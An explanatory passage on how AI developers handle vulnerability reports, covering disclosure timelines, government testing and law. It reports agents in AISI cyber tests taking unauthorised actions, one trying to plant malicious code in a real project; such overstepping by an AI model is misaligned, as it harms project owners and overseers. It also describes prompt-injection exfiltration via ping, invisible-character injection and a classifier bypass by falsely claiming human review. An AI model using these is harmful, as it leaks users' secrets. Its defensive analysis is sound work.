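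The notice mattered because Amazon Q runs on users' own computers. Rehberger's posts warned some users in August, but he says in Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* that he didn't know which version fixed a related leak. AWS had told him it planned no advisory, but it evidently reconsidered and named the version in the October bulletin.

Anthropic fixed a similar leak in Claude Code faster. The assistant could run a few network commands without asking, including "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. Hidden instructions could make it put a password into the address it was checking. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* dates the report to 26 May and the fix to 6 June, 11 days later. The CVE record, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), appeared on 16 August, 82 days after the report. That delay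 probably did less harm than Amazon's because Claude Code updates itself.

But Anthropic isn't always this quick. Datadog Security Labs reports that Anthropic took 79 days to patch a flaw in MCP Inspector, its tool for testing MCP servers. That flaw had a severity score of 9.4, compared with 7.1 for the Claude Code leak, yet the fix took seven times as long. The repair may have been harder, but we clearly can't judge how fast a company is from a single case.

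A first mitigation can also fail. Researchers at Phantom Labs told AWS in September 2025 that a supposedly isolated tool for running code on its Bedrock AI platform could leak data. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* reports that AWS released a fix in November but withdrew it two weeks later because of technical problems. By late December, AWS had decided not to try again and had added a warning to its documentation instead. Someone tracking response times in mid-November might therefore have recorded a fix after about two months, even though it didn't last.

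The date of the report can also be a poor starting point. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox three days before Guan reported it, so the interval from report to fix is negative, even though the flaw had exposed users for months. Xint's account of the compaction flaw doesn't date the report, so nobody can calculate the interval for that flaw.

### One reporter and many vendors

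Cases from different researchers are hard to compare because the flaws, the evidence and the reporting channels all differ. A better test is for one team to send similar reports to many vendors. In an early example, Boucher and colleagues sent companies reports about invisible characters, and most of the companies didn't act on them at the time.

The largest recent series of reports concerns a single flaw, described in *Whisper Leak* (2025), that lets an eavesdropper infer what someone is discussing with a chatbot from the size and timing of encrypted network traffic. In June 2025, the researchers notified 28 providers of language models, sending technical details and offering a demonstration on request. They name four that had deployed fixes by November: OpenAI and xAI in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined, for various reasons, and several never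 answered repeated messages.

The four named providers, 14% of the 28, took roughly two to four months. The paper doesn't report how many of the rest refused and how many didn't reply. The difference matters because a provider that refuses has at least assessed the report. Microsoft was the last of the four, even though its security response centre had helped notify the others. xAI was among the first, but it was much slower with the Grok leak a year later.

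Rehberger's "Month of AI Bugs" series covers more kinds of flaw. He published its 29 posts in August 2025, mostly about coding assistants. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists products from 12 companies and projects. The table tracks one report to each of seven of them.

| Vendor and product | Reported in 2025 | Reply | Position when Rehberger published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 26 May | Quickly rated high severity | Fixed after 11 days |
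| Amazon, Amazon Q (leak through "ping") | 5 July | Replied, then had to widen its programme | Fixed after 24 days |
| Microsoft, GitHub Copilot | 29 June | Confirmed, already knew of the flaw | Fixed after 44 days |
| Google, Jules | 21 May | Asked to see the posts in advance | Partly open after 84 days |
| Windsurf | 30 May | Acknowledged within days, then silent | Open after about 12 weeks |
| Cline | 29 May | No assessment | Open after 90 days |
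| Cognition, Devin | 6 April | Acknowledged within days, then silent | Open after 123 days |

The dates for GitHub Copilot come from Cybersecurity News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability*. An eighth vendor, Amp, had also fixed its flaws by the time Rehberger wrote about them. Overall, he reports in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) that many vendors fixed flaws quickly, some within days, while others ignored his reports for months or stopped replying.

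Developers that acknowledged a report quickly did not always follow up quickly. Cognition promises to acknowledge reports within 48 hours but sets no deadline for a fix. In Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Rehberger says the company acknowledged his report a few days after he sent it but did not answer several questions about a fix. When Tenable reported a leak to Google on 3 June 2025, Google acknowledged it the same day. Tenable asked for news two weeks later and again in July, and Google eventually fixed the flaw.

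In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) looked at the first 15 posts and found "an alarming number of cases" in which the vendor had not fixed the flaw within 90 or 120 days. He thought most of these flaws were hard to fix without making the product much less useful. That explanation fits Devin, which has unrestricted internet access so that it can work by itself, but it fits Cline less well. Cline leaked data by loading images from any website, and it would lose little usefulness if it asked the programmer before loading images from unfamiliar sites. Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red's *Cline* that Microsoft had promptly fixed a similar flaw in Copilot Chat the year before.

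The case closest to Boucher's is the slowest. On 22 February 2024, Rehberger reported to Google that its Gemini models followed instructions written in invisible characters, and Google accepted this as a valid bug. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, the attack still worked on 15 August 2025, 540 days later, and had become more reliable because newer models were better at reading the hidden text. To Rehberger's knowledge, OpenAI was the only vendor that had addressed the problem in the model or its API, and Anthropic didn't intend to. Companies that build products on Claude or Gemini therefore have to filter out the characters themselves.

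### Several reporters and one vendor

Comparing reports from different people shows whether a vendor's silence was an accident. Windsurf acknowledged Rehberger's report and then stopped answering. HiddenLayer (2025), an AI security company, emailed Windsurf on 1 August about a similar leak, got no response and published after 77 days. OX Security wrote to both Windsurf and Cursor on 12 October about outdated browser components in their editors, and only Cursor had replied when OX published. But Tenable was discussing a possible fix with Windsurf in early September, although Tenable was still asking for updates a few days before its planned publication in October. Someone surveying reporters could therefore count Windsurf as responsive or silent, depending on whom they asked.

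Cline's record is more consistent. Rehberger's report led to a public complaint on GitHub after 35 days, because nobody seemed to be reading the reports in Cline's private security channel. Cline closed the complaint the same day without discussing the flaws. In August, another security company reported that Cline could leak keys through "ping". Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) appeared 83 days later. On 1 January 2026, a researcher reported that anyone could take control of an AI assistant in Cline's own GitHub project by opening an issue. Khan published an explanation of the attack in *Clinejection* on 9 February, after three further messages brought no reply. Cline has since removed the vulnerable set-up.

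A report can go unanswered without anyone deciding to ignore it. Mindgard tried for seven months to get an answer from Cursor about a flaw that made it risky to open an untrusted project. Cursor's head of security eventually explained that an automation failure had stopped the report from entering the company's HackerOne process. The flaw was still unpatched when Mindgard published. Cursor's explanation is believable, since it did answer OX. But a company that sends a monthly test message to its own reporting address would notice such a failure much sooner.

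### Why published cases mislead

Public cases are not a random sample. An unfixed flaw may stay secret because the researcher is still waiting for a fix or has signed a non-disclosure agreement. If many such flaws exist, the public record makes developers look faster than they are.

Quick fixes can go unreported too. A researcher may not think a flaw that was fixed the next day is worth writing about, and the developer may not announce the fix. AWS, for example, at first planned not to announce its fix. Journalists also have more reason to cover a company that ignored a warning for months. These omissions make developers look slower. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the average time in published cases could be too long or too short.

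Publication can speed up a fix. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues, which found that software vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public. A fix two days after a critical article is therefore weak evidence of how long the developer would have taken without one.

Rehberger's series avoids some of these problems because it includes both fast and slow responses, and he says he found flaws in every coding agent he reviewed. But he published everything in the same month, so vendors had different amounts of time to fix their flaws before publication. Cognition had 123 days and still had not fixed its flaw, while Amazon had about six weeks. If Amazon's fix had taken two months, its flaw would also have counted as unfixed in August, even though Cognition had already taken about twice as long.

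### How to count flaws that are still open

Suppose a researcher reports five flaws. The developers fix three of them, after 5, 20 and 60 days. The other two are still open when she last checks, at 30 and 90 days. The median for the fixed flaws is 20 days, but this leaves out the two open flaws, which have both already taken longer than that.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They often use a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as somebody was following them. For the five reports, it works like this:

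| Day | Event | Reports being followed just before | Estimated share still open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Fix | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | Fix | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 | Last check, still open | 3 | 60% |
| 60 | Fix | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 90 | Last check, still open | 1 | 30% |

On each day with a fix, the researcher multiplies the previous share by the fraction of followed reports that remained open. A report's last check doesn't change the share, but it removes the report from later calculations. The estimated median is day 60, the first day on which the share falls to half or less.

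With only five reports, 60 days is a rough figure. The true median lies between 31 and 60 days. It would be 31 if the developer fixed the third flaw on day 31, just after she stopped checking, and 60 if that flaw stayed open past day 60.

The method also assumes that flaws in reports the researcher stops following are as likely to be fixed later as those in the other open reports. This is reasonable if she stopped because her project ended, but wrong if she stopped because the developer had refused to fix the flaw, which may then stay open for good. She should report refusals separately.

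The same reasoning applies to the seven vendors in Rehberger's table. The three fixed flaws took a median of 24 days to fix, but the other four were still at least partly open after about 12 weeks or more, so the median for all seven must be longer than about 12 weeks. Adding Amp could easily change this result, because four flaws would then be fixed and four open.

### Does 90 days suit a hosted model?

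The customary 90 days give a developer time to write a fix and, for installed software, users some time to install it. The installation time is mostly unnecessary when the developer runs the product on its own servers. After Tenable reported in April 2025 that Gemini could leak personal details through a link, Google went back to an earlier version of the model. It had confirmed the report within a day and paid a bounty within six days.

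Hosted products can still take months to fix. SC Media reports that Google took from June to November 2025 to resolve GeminiJack, a leak in its Gemini Enterprise product that Noma Security had found. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak and eight to fix CoSnitch. A developer can change a hosted system within hours, but it first has to find a fix that works and doesn't break something else. Otherwise it may have to withdraw the fix, as AWS did with Bedrock.

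Two deadlines would suit hosted products better than one. For a severe leak, researchers could expect a first mitigation within days, since the developer can temporarily switch off image loading or outside connections. The developer could then have 90 days or longer for the full fix, because most users would be safer in the meantime. Switching off a feature would be excessive for a minor flaw, since users would lose it for a while.

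A fixed deadline is particularly awkward when many vendors have the same flaw. If *Whisper Leak* had been published 90 days after the June reports, it would have come out before Microsoft's fix in October. Waiting until November protected Microsoft's customers but left the customers of providers that had refused or ignored the report uninformed for longer. Had they known, those customers could have avoided sensitive subjects or changed provider.

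### When several people can find the same flaw

Delaying publication protects users only until attackers learn of the flaw, and AI tools may help them find it sooner. Rehberger found the "ping" leak in Amazon Q by searching the product's code for commands that ran without approval, then asking ChatGPT which of them could leak data. Anyone else with the code could have done the same. AWS's bulletin thanks three separate parties for their work on the flaws it covers.

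Publishing a flaw in one product can also help people find it in another. Mindgard found the "ping" leak in Cline 13 days after Rehberger published the Claude Code version. Mindgard may have found it independently, but by then an attacker could have read about the technique and tried it on other coding assistants.

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, considered in April 2026 whether to make some reports public as soon as they arrive. His projects keep reports private for at most 90 days. Stanley (2026) says in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that so many reports now come in that people accidentally reveal more of them early. Developers also paste private reports into public AI services for help with a fix. If the reports were public, many more volunteers could help.

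His colleagues disagreed. Some business contracts for AI services bar training on customers' prompts, and new data takes about six months to reach a public model anyway, longer than the 90-day limit. They also argued that AI searches are slow and expensive, so one person finding a flaw doesn't mean others will easily find it. Stanley decided to keep the existing system for now but avoid unnecessary secrecy.

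Early figures on attacks give some support to his colleagues. YesWeHack, a bug bounty platform, cites an analysis by the security company VulnCheck of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), a rate no higher than for flaws that people found without it. But the analysis covers only public discoveries, so it can't show how many flaws attackers found with AI and kept secret.

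Melissa Hathaway instead calls for faster fixes and investment in automated repair, in an article whose abstract Schneier (2026) shares in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Automated repair isn't yet reliable enough to justify much shorter deadlines by itself. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a 2026 test in which AI models wrote patches for six recent vulnerabilities, including one in Google's Gemini CLI. Only 26% of the patches were complete fixes. Another 20.1% removed the vulnerability but changed how the software behaved, and 49.3% didn't remove it at all. A developer that released such patches without careful testing would have a short time to first mitigation, but about half the patches would leave the vulnerability in place.

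## What makes developers act, and what deters reports?

OpenAI says that in July 2025 it fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, within one business day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tested Fable 5's safeguards a year later, had reported the flaws. OpenAI was already working with CAISI, and this kind of private cooperation may make developers act. Money, publicity and the law may too, but the evidence is much better for some of these pressures than for others.

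### What government testers found

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found flaws that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's later safety bounty requires prompt injections to succeed at roughly the same rate.

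CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports instead that it was OpenAI's engineers who thought the flaws useless. OpenAI's post, which the article summarises, clearly attributes that view to CAISI. The article therefore describes a developer underrating a report, when by OpenAI's account the testers underrated their own finding.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025, OpenAI gave AISI models with some protections removed, unreleased versions of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans accounts. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product,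 to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers.

Both institutes also tested the classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they knew how close each attempt came to getting through. They found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed some text could get it past a classifier, and Anthropic patched this. They also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations by encoding them. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one jailbreak, which would be closer to a root-cause fix. It doesn't describe the new structure or say how long the work took.

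These accounts come almost entirely from the two companies. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, confirms that its testers had in-depth access but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same for the American testers, and credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". Neither institute gives a date for any fix, so OpenAI is the only source for the one-day figure.

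### Why was OpenAI so quick?

How developers respond probably depends a lot on the type of flaw. CAISI's attack combined conventional software vulnerabilities with a weakness in the AI, and OpenAI could stop it by fixing the conventional vulnerabilities, even if hidden instructions could still hijack the agent. DeepSeek closed its open database within an hour of a report from researchers it had never dealt with, so a developer doesn't need a close relationship with the reporter to fix an ordinary security flaw quickly.

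OpenAI also chose which cases to describe. It says how long it took to fix CAISI's two flaws but gives no times for AISI's reports, some of which required it to retrain classifiers. If those fixes took weeks, the typical response was much slower than one day. OpenAI could publish the dates of all these reports and fixes without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

Access helped the testers find flaws and explain them. AISI could read a monitoring model's reasoning and tell OpenAI why the model had missed an attack, whereas an outsider would see only that the attack had worked. Regular meetings also kept reports from getting lost the way Mindgard's did at Cursor. But good contacts don't guarantee a fast fix, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found.

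The testers' authority is harder to assess. Both arrangements were voluntary, so neither institute could order a fix, although a company may want to please a government that could regulate it. A developer can also withhold access. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

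A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. Nothing in Ticong's account shows that Anthropic withheld the new model because of these findings, and Anthropic had acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour. Still, testers who need an invitation have some reason to worry that an embarrassing finding will affect whether they are invited again.

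### Money and publicity

Earlier research on conventional software, which Piao and colleagues cite, found that bounties increase the number of reports and often cost less than a company's own security work. This is good evidence that money attracts reporters, but it doesn't show that paying for a report makes a developer fix the flaw. GitHub, for example, paid Guan for reporting a leak but still classified it as a known limitation.

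Losing customers would cost a developer far more than paying a bounty. After Moore's study of leaked prompts, OpenRouter removed three providers and Atlas Cloud stopped sending requests to MiniMax. These companies acted around the time the findings became public, so the effect of commercial pressure is hard to separate from that of publicity.

The best evidence that publicity makes developers act is *Actionable Auditing*, which found that the three companies named in an earlier audit had improved their products, though they had first been warned privately. Publicity can also lead to a quick change that does little about the harm, such as X's decision to limit Grok's image editing to paying users.

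### What the law requires after a report

A law can require a developer to receive reports, notify an authority or fix the flaw. A developer can meet one of these duties and still do nothing about the other two. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Receive reports | Notify an authority | Fix the flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act's code of practice | Secure channel for security issues | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | If the company finds the risk unacceptable |
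| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No duty in force yet | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, within 24 hours | Vulnerability handling once the full rules apply |
| California's SB 53 | Public means of contacting the developer | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No general duty |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Public means of contacting the developer | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No general duty |

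The EU AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the code agree to provide secure channels for outsiders to report security issues. They also agree to tell users and other third parties about direct channels for reporting serious incidents, but only "if available".

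A company has two days to notify the authorities after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. A jailbreak that a researcher has demonstrated but nobody has used would usually be a "near miss" at most, so these deadlines wouldn't apply.

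Such a report could still oblige the company to act. Under the code, a company must keep assessing the risks from its models, and if it finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. But the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the EU's AI Office can read. A company that considered a reported jailbreak trivial could leave it alone and still comply.

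The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and usually to the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time.

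An outside report can therefore start the deadline if it contains evidence of real attacks. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a customer's complaint or a media report counts the same as any other source of knowledge. But most researchers in the earlier cases reported flaws that nobody was known to have exploited. By Microsoft's account, for example, EchoLeak affected no customers, so this duty would not have applied even if the law had been in force. The law is also a better fit for coding assistants that people install than for chatbots that run entirely on the developer's servers.

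Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, expect the new duty to increase the pressure on companies to fix vulnerabilities and tell customers about them. That seems likely, since a company that has just reported an attack to the authorities will find it awkward to leave the flaw unfixed. But the duty is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the full technical requirements apply only from December 2027.

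The two American laws concern much rarer events. *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's parameters or its developer loses control of it. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI involved guidance on a chemical weapon, but it wouldn't count under either law unless it led to a disaster.

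If an incident counts and people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Otherwise, the deadline is 15 days in California. In New York, it is 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state of California, which gives a researcher another option if a developer doesn't answer. But CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state publishes only anonymised information about them each year, so the reports put little public pressure on any particular company.

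Both laws may have more effect by holding companies to their own promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can seek penalties if the developer doesn't follow it. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer whose framework promised to fix severe jailbreaks within a week could face a penalty for taking a month, which also gives developers a reason to promise less.

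The strongest legal pressure in any case so far came from outside these laws, when the US government used export controls over Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model within hours, but such an order is hard to use for anything less than a perceived national emergency.

### What discourages people from reporting?

OpenAI's arrangement with AISI shows how account bans can obstruct outside testing. OpenAI says that by the end of the collaboration, finding a universal jailbreak took so many suspicious requests that a malicious user would probably have been banned first. AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off the bans. An independent researcher who sent the same requests would look like a malicious user and would probably be banned before finishing.

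A banned hobbyist may lose only a subscription, but a researcher whose company builds its products on the model could lose much more. Some people will therefore test less thoroughly or not at all, and nobody will know which flaws they would have found. Milder measures, such as OpenAI's identity check on Green and its repeated-word warning, may have the same effect.

People who find a flaw may also have reasons not to report it. Piao and colleagues cite studies in which bug hunters complained about slow replies, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback, and academics described inconsistent procedures and hostility. Ambiguous disclosure policies can leave researchers unsure whether they have permission to test. If a company threatens legal action, a researcher without a lawyer may give up even if the company would lose in court.

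SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers and bars developers from using contracts to silence them. These protections don't cover an outside researcher who finds a jailbreak. Gluck notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

### Safe harbor and shared reports

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer people who test their systems in good faith safe harbor from lawsuits and account bans. Protection from lawsuits is easier to offer because a developer's lawyers can review what a tester did before deciding whether it applies. Protection from bans is harder because an automated system often has to decide whether to ban an account during the test, based on suspicious requests and without evidence of what the tester will do with the answers.

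Anthropic's disclosure policy offers only legal protection, and it excludes adversarial testing of models, so it gives little reassurance to someone looking for jailbreaks.

The EU code goes further. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for running tests or publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company also agrees not to train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. Otherwise, a model might learn to handle those particular tests, and a retest would make it look safer than it was.

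This protection appears in a passage about evaluators whom the company has selected and given free access. It is less clear whether the protection covers a stranger who finds a flaw through an ordinary account, though a stranger is more likely to need it.

The code also limits how long a company can delay publication by these evaluators, normally to 30 business days after it learns of the findings. That is about six weeks, less than half the customary 90 days. The company can delay longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. Many biological jailbreaks could qualify while they still work. A longer delay would be harder to justify once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, but Anthropic's programme for biological jailbreaks requires the company's consent to publish even then.

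In 2025, Longpre and colleagues followed their safe harbor proposal with one for shared flaw reporting. Piao and colleagues describe calls for standardised reports, legal protection and a way to pass reports along the supply chain. With such a system, someone who found a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models could fill in one form, which would go to all five and to the companies that had built products on those models. The system would need to restrict who could read the reports, because an attacker who got into it would find working attacks on many products.

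Developers have adopted parts of this idea. Anthropic lets participants in its programme for cyberattack jailbreaks report a flaw to other developers whose models share it, and the Frontier Model Forum has drafted a common severity scale. But the common form in *FLARE-AI* is still a proposal.

### When an attacker claims to be a researcher

Developers have a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be doing research from account bans. Attackers can make the same claim, and bans are an important part of the protection. If a jailbreak works once in 200 attempts, an attacker who is banned after 20 attempts has about a 10% chance of success. An exempt attacker could make 600 attempts and would have about a 95% chance.

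Developers can instead check who people are before they start testing, as OpenAI does when it selects participants for its biology bounties. This keeps out most impostors, but it also excludes people who find a flaw by accident and favours those backed by a university or company. These drawbacks are probably acceptable for biological weapons, because a successful impostor could do enormous harm.

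Suspending testers' accounts is harder to justify for most other flaws that outsiders report. Someone who shows that an assistant leaks their own test data has learned nothing that would help build a weapon. A developer could let people register an account for this kind of testing, keep the strictest safeguards on, and have a person review any suspension within a few days. An attacker could register too, but would gain little beyond a review of their suspension.
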